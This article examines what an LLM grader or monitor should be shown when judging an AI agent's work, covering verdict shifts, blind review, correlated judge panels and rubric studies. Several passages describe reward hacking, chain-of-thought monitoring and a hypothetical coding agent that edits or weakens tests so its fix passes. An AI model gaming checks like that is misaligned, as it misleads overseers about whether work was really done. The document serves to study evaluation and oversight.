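# What Information an Automated Grader Should See About the Run It Judges

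## What an automated grader is and what it can be shown

An automated grader is a language model that judges the work of another AI system. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use graders because AI systems produce more work than people can read, and a simple program cannot check much of it. For example, two good summaries of the same article may hardly share a sentence, so a program cannot grade them by matching their text to a reference summary.

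Whoever builds a grader decides what goes into its prompt. The prompt may contain only the finished work, or it may also include the instructions behind the work, a record of how the system produced it, an earlier reviewer's opinion, or the system's name. These choices change verdicts. A grader can't reliably detect that an answer contradicts a document missing from its prompt, but extra information can also mislead it. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), adding one false sentence about an earlier review overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts.

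### Graders, judges and monitors

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item under evaluation, C is the context (usually a prompt template, sometimes with conversation history), ⊕ is the operation that combines x and C, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. E can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a selection from a longer list. Any information that a builder can add or withhold is part of x or C.

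A grader can act as a judge, which assesses quality or success (for instance, whether a program works), or as a monitor, which looks for misconduct or rule-breaking (for instance, whether an AI system deleted a file it should not have touched). The same language model can do either job, depending on its prompt.

Much of the work that graders now assess comes from agents, which are AI systems that work in many steps, calling tools such as a code editor or a web browser and responding to the results. The full record of an agent's run, called its trajectory, consists of the instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results and final output. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome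 depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also counts ordinary programs and human reviewers as graders, but for questions about prompts, the relevant graders are language models.

A grader's verdicts on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, add up to the score people use to compare AI systems. A verdict can also become a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one language model read another's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. They then made the monitor's judgment part of the reward, and under light training pressure the resulting agents were more capable and better aligned. OpenAI still aims to keep graders from seeing chains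 of thought during reinforcement learning, because it expects strong pressure on the reasoning to make it less useful for monitoring.

Companies also use graders to oversee agents at work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, routes each tool call through a classifier that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Watcher, a product of the AI safety company Apollo Research, offers two forms of review, according to the company's *Graders*. Trailing review grades a session while it runs and after it ends, and blocking review scores a proposed tool call before it goes through. A grader that has to approve a command before it runs cannot see the result, whereas a benchmark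 judge can see the whole trajectory.

### A bug fix, item by item

Suppose a website lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty, and its owners ask a coding agent to fix this. (The example adapts one from Anthropic's guide.) The agent reads the login code, changes it, runs two tests and reports that the problem is gone. A grader must then decide whether the agent did the job properly. The grader's prompt could contain any of the following.

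| Item | In the login example | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The bug report and the instruction to fix it | Standard |
| System prompt | The operator's standing rules, such as a ban on editing test files | Standard |
| Rubric or reference answer | A list of criteria, or a known good fix | Standard |
| Repository | The website's code before and after the change | Evidence |
| Reasoning | The agent's written thoughts about the cause of the bug | Evidence |
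| Commands | The agent's file reads, edits and test runs | Evidence |
| Test results | The output of the two login tests | Evidence and verdict |
| Final message | The agent's statement that the bug is gone | Evidence |
| Benchmark score | A pass or fail from the benchmark's own checks | About the run |
| Earlier reviewer's note | "I think this one failed" | About the run |
| Model's name | The name of the language model behind the agent | About the author |
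| Use of the verdict | A warning that a fail will lead to retraining | About the run |

Evidence shows the grader what the agent did and what resulted. The source of the evidence matters because the agent writes its own reasoning and final message, while the output of an untampered test comes from the software. Standards define what counts as good work. A grader that hasn't been told that editing test files is banned could see the agent rewrite a test and find nothing wrong.

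Information about the run or its author is different, because the login code would be just as good or bad if another model had written it or if no reviewer had seen it. A careful reviewer's note may still contain a useful hint, but it may also sway the grader without good reason. Clinical trials and forensic laboratories sometimes keep comparable facts from their assessors for that reason, a practice called blinding. Some real systems do show graders earlier verdicts. In Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a small, fast model screens the agent's actions first. A larger model then examines the doubtful ones, and it receives the small model's assessment and a history of recent human decisions.

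Test results can contain both evidence and verdicts. A log line recording that the server accepted an empty password is evidence, which the grader can compare with the request. The line "2 passed" is already a verdict, and it depends on what whoever wrote the tests chose to check. Such verdicts can be wrong. Anthropic's engineers recount that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the checking program rejected the answer 96.12 when it expected 96.124991… and some task descriptions were ambiguous. After repairs, and with a less restrictive framework around the model, the score rose to 95%. In the login example, the agent could also have weakened the tests until they passed, and the grader could detect this only from the agent's commands or the changed files.

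A builder can also give the grader tools instead of a fixed bundle of text. The judges that Brown and colleagues tested could run code, query databases and open files in the finished workspace. The information such a grader sees depends partly on which files it opens and what code and queries it runs.

### What grading tools pass by default

Many teams rely on their evaluation software's defaults instead of making these choices one by one. UK AISI's *Model Grading* documents the graders in Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. By default, the grader receives the original question, the final answer, a criterion and grading instructions. For the login bug, the first three are the bug report, the agent's closing message and a line on what a good fix should do. The grader doesn't see the commands or the test output unless the agent quotes them in its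 message. A single setting adds the full chat history, and a custom template can add anything else the builder has stored with the task. If the builder doesn't specify a grader, Inspect uses the model under evaluation to grade its own work.

Inspect Scout, which searches stored trajectories, starts from the whole record. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, its default prompt includes the agent's reasoning and tool use but drops system messages. In the login example, this default would show the grader the edit but not the ban on editing test files. The default template also leaves out the run's score, the model's name, the running time and any error message, though custom templates can include them.

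Long runs may also have to be split or shortened before grading. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, when a trajectory is too long for the grader's context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), Scout splits it into segments, grades each one separately and combines the results. The grader might then see the agent's promise to leave the tests alone in one segment and the edit that broke the promise in another, but never both together. Microsoft's tool Vally sends the judge a timeline of the run and, according to Microsoft's *Grader*, shortens long timelines to the beginning and the end. In a long debugging session, the agent may well have tried something it should not have in the omitted middle.

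In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) observe that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt, the policy an AI system had to follow, or the tools it called. Missing information is easy to overlook because the grader returns a verdict anyway. Pydantic's *llm as a judge* explains that when a judge "scores confidently and wrongly", it usually hasn't been shown the question. Pydantic's own judge omits both the task input and the expected output by default. Anthropic's engineers recommend letting a grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

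### How researchers measure the effect of one item

The basic experiment keeps the work and the grader fixed and adds or removes one item of information shown to the grader. Stored trajectories make this practical because a researcher can regrade a run months later without rerunning the agent. The grader's version and instructions also have to stay the same, or the comparison mixes two changes.

Kumar and colleagues used this design on seven public benchmarks, mostly of single texts and answers. Their "blind" judge saw the output and, on some benchmarks, the question. Their "informed" judge also saw the material that the output had to be consistent with, such as the source article. Blinding in medicine withholds information that could bias an assessor, whereas this blind judge lacked information it needed. Brown and colleagues applied the design to long agent runs, with and without a note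 claiming that an expert had already reviewed the run.

The verdict shift is the change in a grader's verdicts on identical work when only the information shown to it changes. To tell whether a shift is an improvement, researchers need the ground truth, which is the correct verdict established independently of the grader. Brown and colleagues took it from the programs that check task success in each dataset. Where no such program exists, people have to supply the correct verdict, and UK AISI advises that subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful, may need several annotators. A harmful flip occurs when the added information changes a correct verdict to a wrong one, and a helpful flip occurs when it changes a wrong verdict to a correct one.

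Suppose a grader judges 100 attempts at the login bug, first without a reviewer's note and then with one that reads "I think this one failed". The figures are invented.

| | Right with the note | Wrong with the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the note | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong without the note | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The note changed 14 of 100 verdicts. The harmful flip rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, and the helpful flip rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The note looks useful on those two percentages, yet accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, because the grader had four times as many right verdicts to lose as wrong ones to mend. If a is the accuracy without the note, h the harmful flip rate and g the helpful flip rate, then

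change in accuracy = (1 − a) × g − a × h

If a grader is 80% accurate, an added item improves its overall accuracy only if the share of wrong verdicts it corrects is more than four times the share of right verdicts it spoils. If the grader is 95% accurate, the share corrected must be more than 19 times the share spoiled.

Some verdicts would change even without the note, because graders' output is often partly random. UK AISI warns that repeated grading of the same borderline answer can produce different grades, even at the lowest randomness setting. Brown and colleagues therefore judged every run three times without the note and three times with it, and compared the majority verdicts. In a follow-up that varied the note's wording, they also tried a neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of the claim from the effect of a longer prompt.

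The direction in which an added item pushes verdicts also matters. In the invented example, the note can push them only towards "fail". If 30 of the 80 right verdicts were already fails, the note could flip only the other 50 to a wrong verdict, and it flipped 16% of those. Published figures show the same effect. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), an analysis of 100,668 altered prompts, the odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high for verdicts that had been right on the original prompt as for those that had been wrong. Most of the alterations favoured the worse response or counted against the better one, so they could flip only right verdicts.

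Brown and colleagues always made the note contradict the grader's first verdict, so that every verdict could flip. This meant the note was false whenever the verdict was right and true whenever the verdict was wrong. Their rates measure how much a note can sway a grader. The harm done by real notes also depends on how often the reviewers who write them are mistaken.

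## When more information should help a grader and when it should not

An ideal reasoner, one that gives every fact its proper weight, can never expect to do worse by looking at information that takes no resources to obtain. But graders are not ideal reasoners, and people and other programs act on their verdicts. A fact that improves one grader's verdict can still worsen a panel's vote, a benchmark's ranking or the behaviour of an agent in training.

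### The case for showing everything

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* sets out an argument by the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose someone who must choose between two actions can first make a free observation. Both actions are still open afterwards, because "the person is free to ignore the observation". Looking therefore can't lower the expected result, and it raises it if some possible observation would change the choice. The argument assumes that the person picks the action with the highest expected value, wants the same things after looking as before, and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. It also concerns the average over many cases, so a usually reliable witness can still mislead an ideal reasoner in a particular case.

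Suppose a grader must accept or reject 1,000 attempted fixes for the login bug, of which 950 are sound. (The figures in this and the other worked examples are invented.) The tests fail on 95 of the sound fixes (10%) and 35 of the 50 unsound ones (70%). A grader that never sees the test log and accepts every fix is right 950 times. A grader that sees the log and rejects every fix with a failed test is right 890 times. An ideal reasoner with the log would notice that most failures come from sound fixes, accept every fix anyway and also be right 950 times.

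That holds if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If accepting a broken login does more than about 2.7 times the damage of rejecting a sound fix (95 divided by 35), the ideal reasoner should reject every fix with a failed test, and the log becomes valuable. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of information more informative than another if, however harmful each possible mistake is, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. He proved that this holds whenever a person who has only the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise. For problems with two possible truths, such as "sound" and "unsound", he also proved the converse. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the equivalence to sources with infinitely many outcomes.

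By this standard, a full trajectory is at least as informative as any summary written from it, and a prompt is at least as informative as the same prompt with one item removed. Many other pairs can't be ranked. For example, the command log may show that the agent deleted a file and restored it, which can't be seen in the final repository, while the repository contains code that doesn't appear in the log. A builder with room for only one has to consider which mistakes matter most.

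### Distinctions missing from the input

A second argument for showing more comes from information theory. If the truth can affect a verdict only through the grader's input, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(truth; verdict) ≤ I(truth; input)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. A stronger model or a longer chain of thought may extract more from the input, but neither can recover a fact that the input lacks. The grader's general knowledge from training sometimes supplies the missing fact, but it won't include the rules that one company gave its agent last week.

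Kumar and colleagues derive a condition for an adequate input from work by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Let w be everything the output had to respect, s(w) the part of it that the grader sees, and V(y, w) the correct verdict on an output y. The input is adequate if, for any two situations w and w′,

s(w) = s(w′) implies V(y, w) = V(y, w′) for every y

A grader needs enough information to tell apart two situations that deserve different verdicts. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't settle the cost. That answer would have been right if the passages hadn't mentioned cost, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in any of three runs, but flagged the answer once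 it had the passages. Without the passages, the two situations look the same to the judge, so any fixed verdict is wrong in one of them.

The condition also allows a builder to leave information out. If two situations deserve the same verdict on every possible output, the grader doesn't need to tell them apart. A grader checking the login fix needs to see the ban on editing test files but probably not the rest of the company's style guide.

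A grader with adequate input can reach a correct verdict, but it can still overlook the decisive line. The theory also does not predict how much a given omission harms grading. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they could test, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they drew from the theory failed. Measuring the harm requires running the grader both with and without the source material.

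### Hints that a grader weighs badly

Savage's argument breaks down when the reasoner can't ignore what it ought to ignore. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who receives advice from an AI system, and they split the benefit of the advice into two parts:

benefit = marginal value of the advice − behavioural penalty

The marginal value of advice is what a perfect user would gain by adding it to what they already know, and it is never negative. The penalty is the loss from using the advice imperfectly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. Their model concerns people, but the same division applies to any imperfect reasoner. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) likewise treats language-model agents as imperfect at updating on new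 information, so a misleading document can leave them more uncertain than before.

For a grader that returns pass or fail, the two parts reduce to simple arithmetic. Let a be the grader's accuracy on its own and c the accuracy of a hint, such as an earlier reviewer's note. Assume that the hint's mistakes are independent of the grader's, and that a hint that agrees with the grader's verdict does not change it. Let h be the chance that a wrong hint overturns a correct verdict, and g the chance that a correct hint fixes a wrong verdict. The grader and the hint can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

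| Grader alone | Hint | How often | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | a·c | None |
| Right | Wrong | a·(1 − c) | Loses a share h |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − a)·c | Gains a share g |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − a)·(1 − c) | None |

Adding up the gains and losses gives

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·c·g − a·(1 − c)·h

The harmful flip rate defined earlier equals (1 − c)·h here, and the helpful flip rate equals c·g. Separating c from h and g is useful because c is a property of the reviewer, while h and g are properties of the grader. Brown and colleagues' experiment measures h and g but not c.

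Setting the change to zero and solving for c gives the break-even accuracy of the hint:

c* = a·h / (a·h + (1 − a)·g)

When h and g are equal, c* equals a, so a grader that yields to true and false hints equally often gains only from hints more accurate than its own verdicts. Suppose a grader is 80% accurate and yields to 40% of the hints that contradict it, whether they are true or false. Notes from a reviewer who is right 70% of the time would lower its accuracy to 76%. If the grader instead yielded to 60% of the true hints that contradict it and 20% of the false ones, the same notes would raise its accuracy to 83.6%. It could do this by checking the hint against the evidence, or by yielding only when it was unsure of its own verdict.

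| Grader's own accuracy | c* if g is three times h | c* if g equals h | c* if h is twice g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.1% | 80% | 88.9% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 86.4% | 95% | 97.4% |

The more accurate the grader, the more accurate a hint has to be to help. An ideal reasoner that couldn't tell which of its verdicts were doubtful would follow every hint when c is above a and none when c is below it, so hints would never make it less accurate. The formula changes if the hint's mistakes are related to the grader's. A hint from a similar model will often be wrong on the same runs as the grader, where it can only confirm the error. In that case, the c in the first term should be the hint's accuracy on runs the grader gets wrong, and the c in the second should be its accuracy on runs the grader gets right.

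### Copied votes and double counting

Builders often run several graders and take a majority vote, hoping that one grader's mistakes won't be another's. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three graders are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third graders see the first verdict and copy it, the panel is right only when the first grader is, so accuracy stays at 80%. If each of them copies half the time at random and otherwise judges independently, the panel reaches 82.4%, which is only a quarter of the original gain, because a single copied vote gives the first grader a majority. Each grader still looks 80% accurate when tested alone, so a builder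 who checks only individual accuracy won't notice the loss.

Real panels begin with much less independence than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The items were short texts, not agent runs, and no model saw another's answer. The number of effective votes follows from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

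effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The panel's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same error patterns was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

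Graders' verdicts are already highly correlated, and showing graders each other's verdicts would probably increase that correlation. Sharing a verdict may still be worthwhile if the later grader is good at finding mistakes and its verdict replaces the first. But a builder who wants the votes to count separately has good reason to collect them all before any grader sees another's.

Double counting is a related problem, and it can happen even when every grader reasons perfectly. Suppose sound and unsound fixes are equally common, and a first grader that is right 80% of the time passes a fix. The odds that the fix is sound are then 4 to 1. A second grader has separate evidence, equally strong, that the fix is unsound. If it has also seen the first verdict, it correctly reports even odds, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. A program that multiplies the two reports as though they were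 independent counts the first verdict twice. It gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence that the fix is sound, even though the evidence is evenly balanced. If both graders' evidence had favoured a pass, the correct odds would be 16 to 1, but the program would report 64 to 1.

The program could avoid the mistake by using only the second report, or by correcting for the overlap if someone recorded what each grader saw. People often make no such correction. Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect, and in their model its effect depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the advice helps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI system makes decisions worse, but advice from a sufficiently capable one helps despite the double counting. With heavy overlap, giving the person the advice is never the best option, and either the person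 or the AI system should decide alone.

### Facts that the question excludes

Some facts would improve a grader's prediction but still don't belong in its verdict. Suppose fixes from model A work 90% of the time and fixes from model B 60% of the time. When a grader can't tell from the code whether a fix works, the model's name is useful evidence, and someone deciding whether to install that fix should want the grader to use it. But in a benchmark that compares the two models, a grader that sees the names could pass a doubtful fix from A and fail an identical one from B, so the new scores would partly reflect the models' reputations.

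Questions about conduct can exclude facts too. Whether an agent made a reasonable decision depends on what it knew at the time, so the later result isn't part of the standard, although it may be some evidence of how good the decision was. An ideal reasoner could see the name or the result and still answer the question as asked, but a real grader may start answering an easier one, such as whether the work will turn out well.

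Economists study a version of this problem in which the decider wants something different from the person who delegates the decision and supplies the information. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example with two equally likely states of the world. An uninformed decider takes an action worth about 0.71 to the delegator, but a fully informed one uses the information well for its own ends and takes an action worth nothing to the delegator. Similarly, if a grader favours work from its own model family, showing it which model produced the work may help it favour that work more consistently.

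### When the graded agent can respond

In Savage's argument, the truth is fixed, but people adapt to what others know about them. Wheeler recounts a game, devised by the economist Martin Osborne, in which two players each earn 2 when neither knows the true state of the world. If one learns the state and the other knows this, the informed player earns at most 1.5, because the other player changes strategy. An agent in training can also adapt to its grader. OpenAI aims to keep chains of thought away from graders during reinforcement learning because of a similar concern.

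Two results from economics seem to give opposite advice about such cases. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who can't observe a worker's effort and pays according to the result, x, which also depends on luck. Should pay depend on a further signal, y, as well? Holmstrom's answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that y can make both sides better off if and only if it reveals something about effort that x doesn't. The signal is worthless exactly when the probability of seeing x and y at effort e splits into two factors,

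f(x, y; e) = m(x, y) · k(x; e)

because y then has no part in the only factor that involves effort. Statisticians call x a sufficient statistic in that case.

Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can break because of a component outside his control. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays him more when the failure wasn't his. A record that the test server crashed would give a coding agent's grader the same kind of information. Even a very noisy signal has some value, since the contract can give it a small weight. The proof relies on a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a replacement condition for settings where the shortcut may fail. Holmstrom notes that an informative signal may not help if the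 employer can use only a limited class of contracts. A grader restricted to pass or fail could have the same problem, because it can't give a weak signal a small effect.

Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, reach a different conclusion about an evaluator who accepts or rejects projects. She sees an imperfect sign of each project's quality and decides in advance whether she will also see the ability of the person behind it. She can't commit to a standard of acceptance, and by the time she judges a project the effort has already been made, so she only wants to pick good projects. She therefore accepts weaker evidence from people with strong reputations and demands unusually strong evidence from people of low ability. Compared with the ideal standard, she is too lenient with the able and too strict with the rest, which weakens the incentive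 to work hard. Blind review holds everyone to one standard and often gives better incentives, but it discards useful information about which projects are good.

The two results differ mainly because Holmstrom's employer sets the rule before the work begins and keeps to it. Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator decides afterwards, so she can bind herself only by not knowing the worker's ability. If she could promise to hold everyone to the ideal standard, seeing their ability would do no harm. The information also differs, since Holmstrom's signal is about what the worker did, while ability is a trait of the worker. Droege (2019), in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, finds a similar benefit from withholding information in a model of auditions. An evaluator whose bias against a group exceeds a certain threshold prefers a blind audition because it encourages the most able applicants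 to make an effort.

In Taylor and Yildirim's model, the evaluator prefers blind review when most of the people she reviews have high ability, when acceptance is worth a great deal to them, or when the signal of quality is precise. She prefers informed review in the opposite conditions. The case for hiding the model's name is therefore stronger when a grader can run the code and inspect the database, because it then has a fairly precise signal of quality. A grader that has only the agent's closing message loses more by not knowing the name.

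Incentives matter when verdicts feed into training, or when developers adjust their systems to score well. They don't matter when a researcher regrades stored trajectories, because those agents have already acted, so the only concern is whether the verdicts are accurate. Commitment also works differently for software. A program that computes a score from fixed inputs keeps to its rule, but a language model told to disregard a name is committed only as far as it follows the instruction. If the name is left out of the prompt, it can influence the verdict only if the work itself reveals the author.

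## Source material, requirements and reference answers

A grader can compare an answer with the source material it must be consistent with, a list of requirements, or a known good answer. For the login bug, these could be the website's code, the ban on editing test files, and a senior engineer's fix. They are not always interchangeable. A reference answer makes judges much more accurate on questions with a single right answer, but in a test on news summaries it undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the article.

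### The same judge with and without the source

In theory, a grader cannot recover a fact that is missing from its input. Kumar and colleagues measured how much accuracy graders lose without such facts by comparing their blind and informed judges on seven public datasets. Human annotators, an answer key or a checking program supplied the correct verdicts.

| Dataset | Output under review | What the blind judge lacked |
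|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Single claims | The source document |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and descriptions based on supplied text or data | The supplied text or data |
| FRANK | News summaries | The article |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue replies and summaries | The supporting facts or document |
| WMT-MQM | Translations | The original sentence |
| IFEval | Responses to instructions with checkable constraints | The instruction |
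| GSM8K | Solutions to arithmetic word problems | The problem |

The information withheld from the blind judge varied by dataset. On HaluEval's questions, the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting facts, as a deployed judge might. On IFEval and GSM8K, it did not see the task, which is a harsher restriction than most deployed judges face.

LLM-AggreFact gives the clearest result, because the researchers could compare each verdict with a human label. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 claims without the documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.575, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.587. With the documents, all three scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Attaching the document added about 0.2, while switching from Gemini Flash to Opus, which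 costs 10 to 17 times as much, added about 0.01. The document also reduced the share of sound claims that Gemini wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%.

The ordering was the same on RAGTruth, which contains the house-extension answer described earlier. Its standard measure is F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Gemini Flash scored 0.336 with the passages, higher than Opus's 0.217 without them.

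The source helps most when the evidence of an error lies outside the text under review. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where that evidence lies. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. Much of that loss was in translations from English into German and Russian, where showing the English sentence lowered the share by 7 and 11 points respectively. The researchers suspect that the English sentence drew the judge's attention away from errors in the translation's wording. On HaluEval's long documents, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge could not use so much text.

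The study has several weaknesses. All three authors work at one company, Hosho. They recorded their predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so nobody else can confirm that the predictions came before the results. Fewer than half of the predictions they tested met the threshold. The outputs were texts and single answers, not agent runs.

Some results also depend on a second language model, which decided whether the judge's written complaint matched an error that a human had marked. Under this method, giving the judge the source raised the share of RAGTruth errors found from 65% to 91%. A stricter rule, which counted an error as found if it overlapped with text the judge quoted, gave 95% without the source and 92% with it, so the benefit disappeared. But under that rule, a judge that quotes nearly everything will overlap with most errors, whether or not it has identified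 them. The LLM-AggreFact figures and the F1 scores don't use the matching model.

### Wrong documents and relevant sentences

Giving the judge a document helps only if it is the right one. Kumar and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth by replacing each source with another item's source of about the same length.

| What the judge saw | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
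| Answer only | 61% | 12.4 |
| Answer and wrong document | 76% | 20.9 |
| Answer and true source | 92% | 7.5 |

The judge found more errors when given the wrong document, even though the document contained no information about them. It flagged more text, and some of the extra complaints identified real mistakes by chance. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests with deliberately incomplete records, and scores each finding by the reason the judge gives, because a judge can easily flag something for the wrong reason.

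Extra documents did much less harm when the true source was also included. Placing it among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found from 92% to 87%.

The judge also found nearly as many errors when it saw only a small part of the source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, the researchers gave it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Its recall (the share of errors found) was 90.8%, which is 98% of the 92.7% it reached with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

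That 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge still found 87% of the errors when it saw only the other 89% of the source. However, its false alarms nearly tripled, so the nearby sentences mainly helped by keeping the judge from flagging correct text. The false-alarm figures come from only 33 error-free answers, and both measures depend on the matching model.

This way of cutting down a source could also fail on an agent's run, because it finds evidence about what the output mentions. If the coding agent says it fixed the login bug but doesn't mention that it weakened a test, the lines nearest to its claim may not include the test edit.

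The form of the evidence also mattered. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 and recall fell by only half a point. Asking the judge to restate a long document before judging a summary of it lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

### Requirements and rubrics

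Source material and requirements help a judge in different ways. On the same 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues tried every combination of showing the question, the source and a structured list of requirements. Averaged over the combinations, showing the source raised recall by 32 points, and showing the requirements removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. Showing the question improved neither measure. The researchers chose this breakdown after their planned analysis failed, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

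The requirements have to be specific to the task. On IFEval, a judge that knew only the general types of constraint found 38% of violations, while a judge that saw the actual instruction found 78%. Sorting the judge's work by a general list of 25 constraint types raised the share of violations found by 7.7 points, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points. In the login example, "the agent must not edit files in the tests folder" is probably more useful than "check for scope violations".

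Builders often write requirements as a rubric. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call rubrics, reference answers and similar aids "privileged information", because the grader has them and the system under evaluation does not. They ran one test on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, where the grader has to pick the one people preferred. Adding guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. It raised the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 82.1% to 88.0%, almost matching Pro's accuracy without guidelines.

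Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark. For the chat and safety prompts, a language model wrote the guidelines from 20 human-rated examples in each subset, and the grader then used them on the whole subset. The guidelines may therefore reflect this benchmark's preferences as well as general standards.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people. Judges that share a bias can apply a clear rule consistently and still be wrong. The paper also cites earlier findings that representative examples and added context tend to help, while more complex rubrics hurt.

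Tying scores to evidence seems more promising. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns a human rubric into a fixed procedure with evidence that people can inspect. This improved agreement with human scores in most settings across four benchmarks. Expert-written criteria can also limit favouritism. When the best judges in *ProfBench* (2025) applied such criteria to responses from three models, an index of how unevenly they treated the models stayed below 0.5%. Both studies covered written responses, so they don't show how well a rubric works on a long record of actions.

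### When a system acts on a blind judge's advice

Many systems send the judge's criticisms back to the model and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested one round of this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, as writers and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. A program scored the revisions against the constraints or known answers, so these results don't depend on the matching model. The table shows the share of constraints met on IFEval and of correct answers on the other two datasets.

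| | IFEval | HaluEval questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After advice from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After advice from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a correct report of the failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, revising with the blind judge's advice gave worse results than revising without it. With the advice, the writers fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When simply asked to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. In a smaller test over three rounds, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

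Judges can usually see at least part of the task, so the researchers also tested one that saw the user's request but not the constraints on format, length and wording, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. Its advice lowered the pass rate by 8 points, while simply asking for a revision raised it by about 6. Inspect Scout drops system messages by default, which could cause the same problem if a team fed its verdicts back to an agent.

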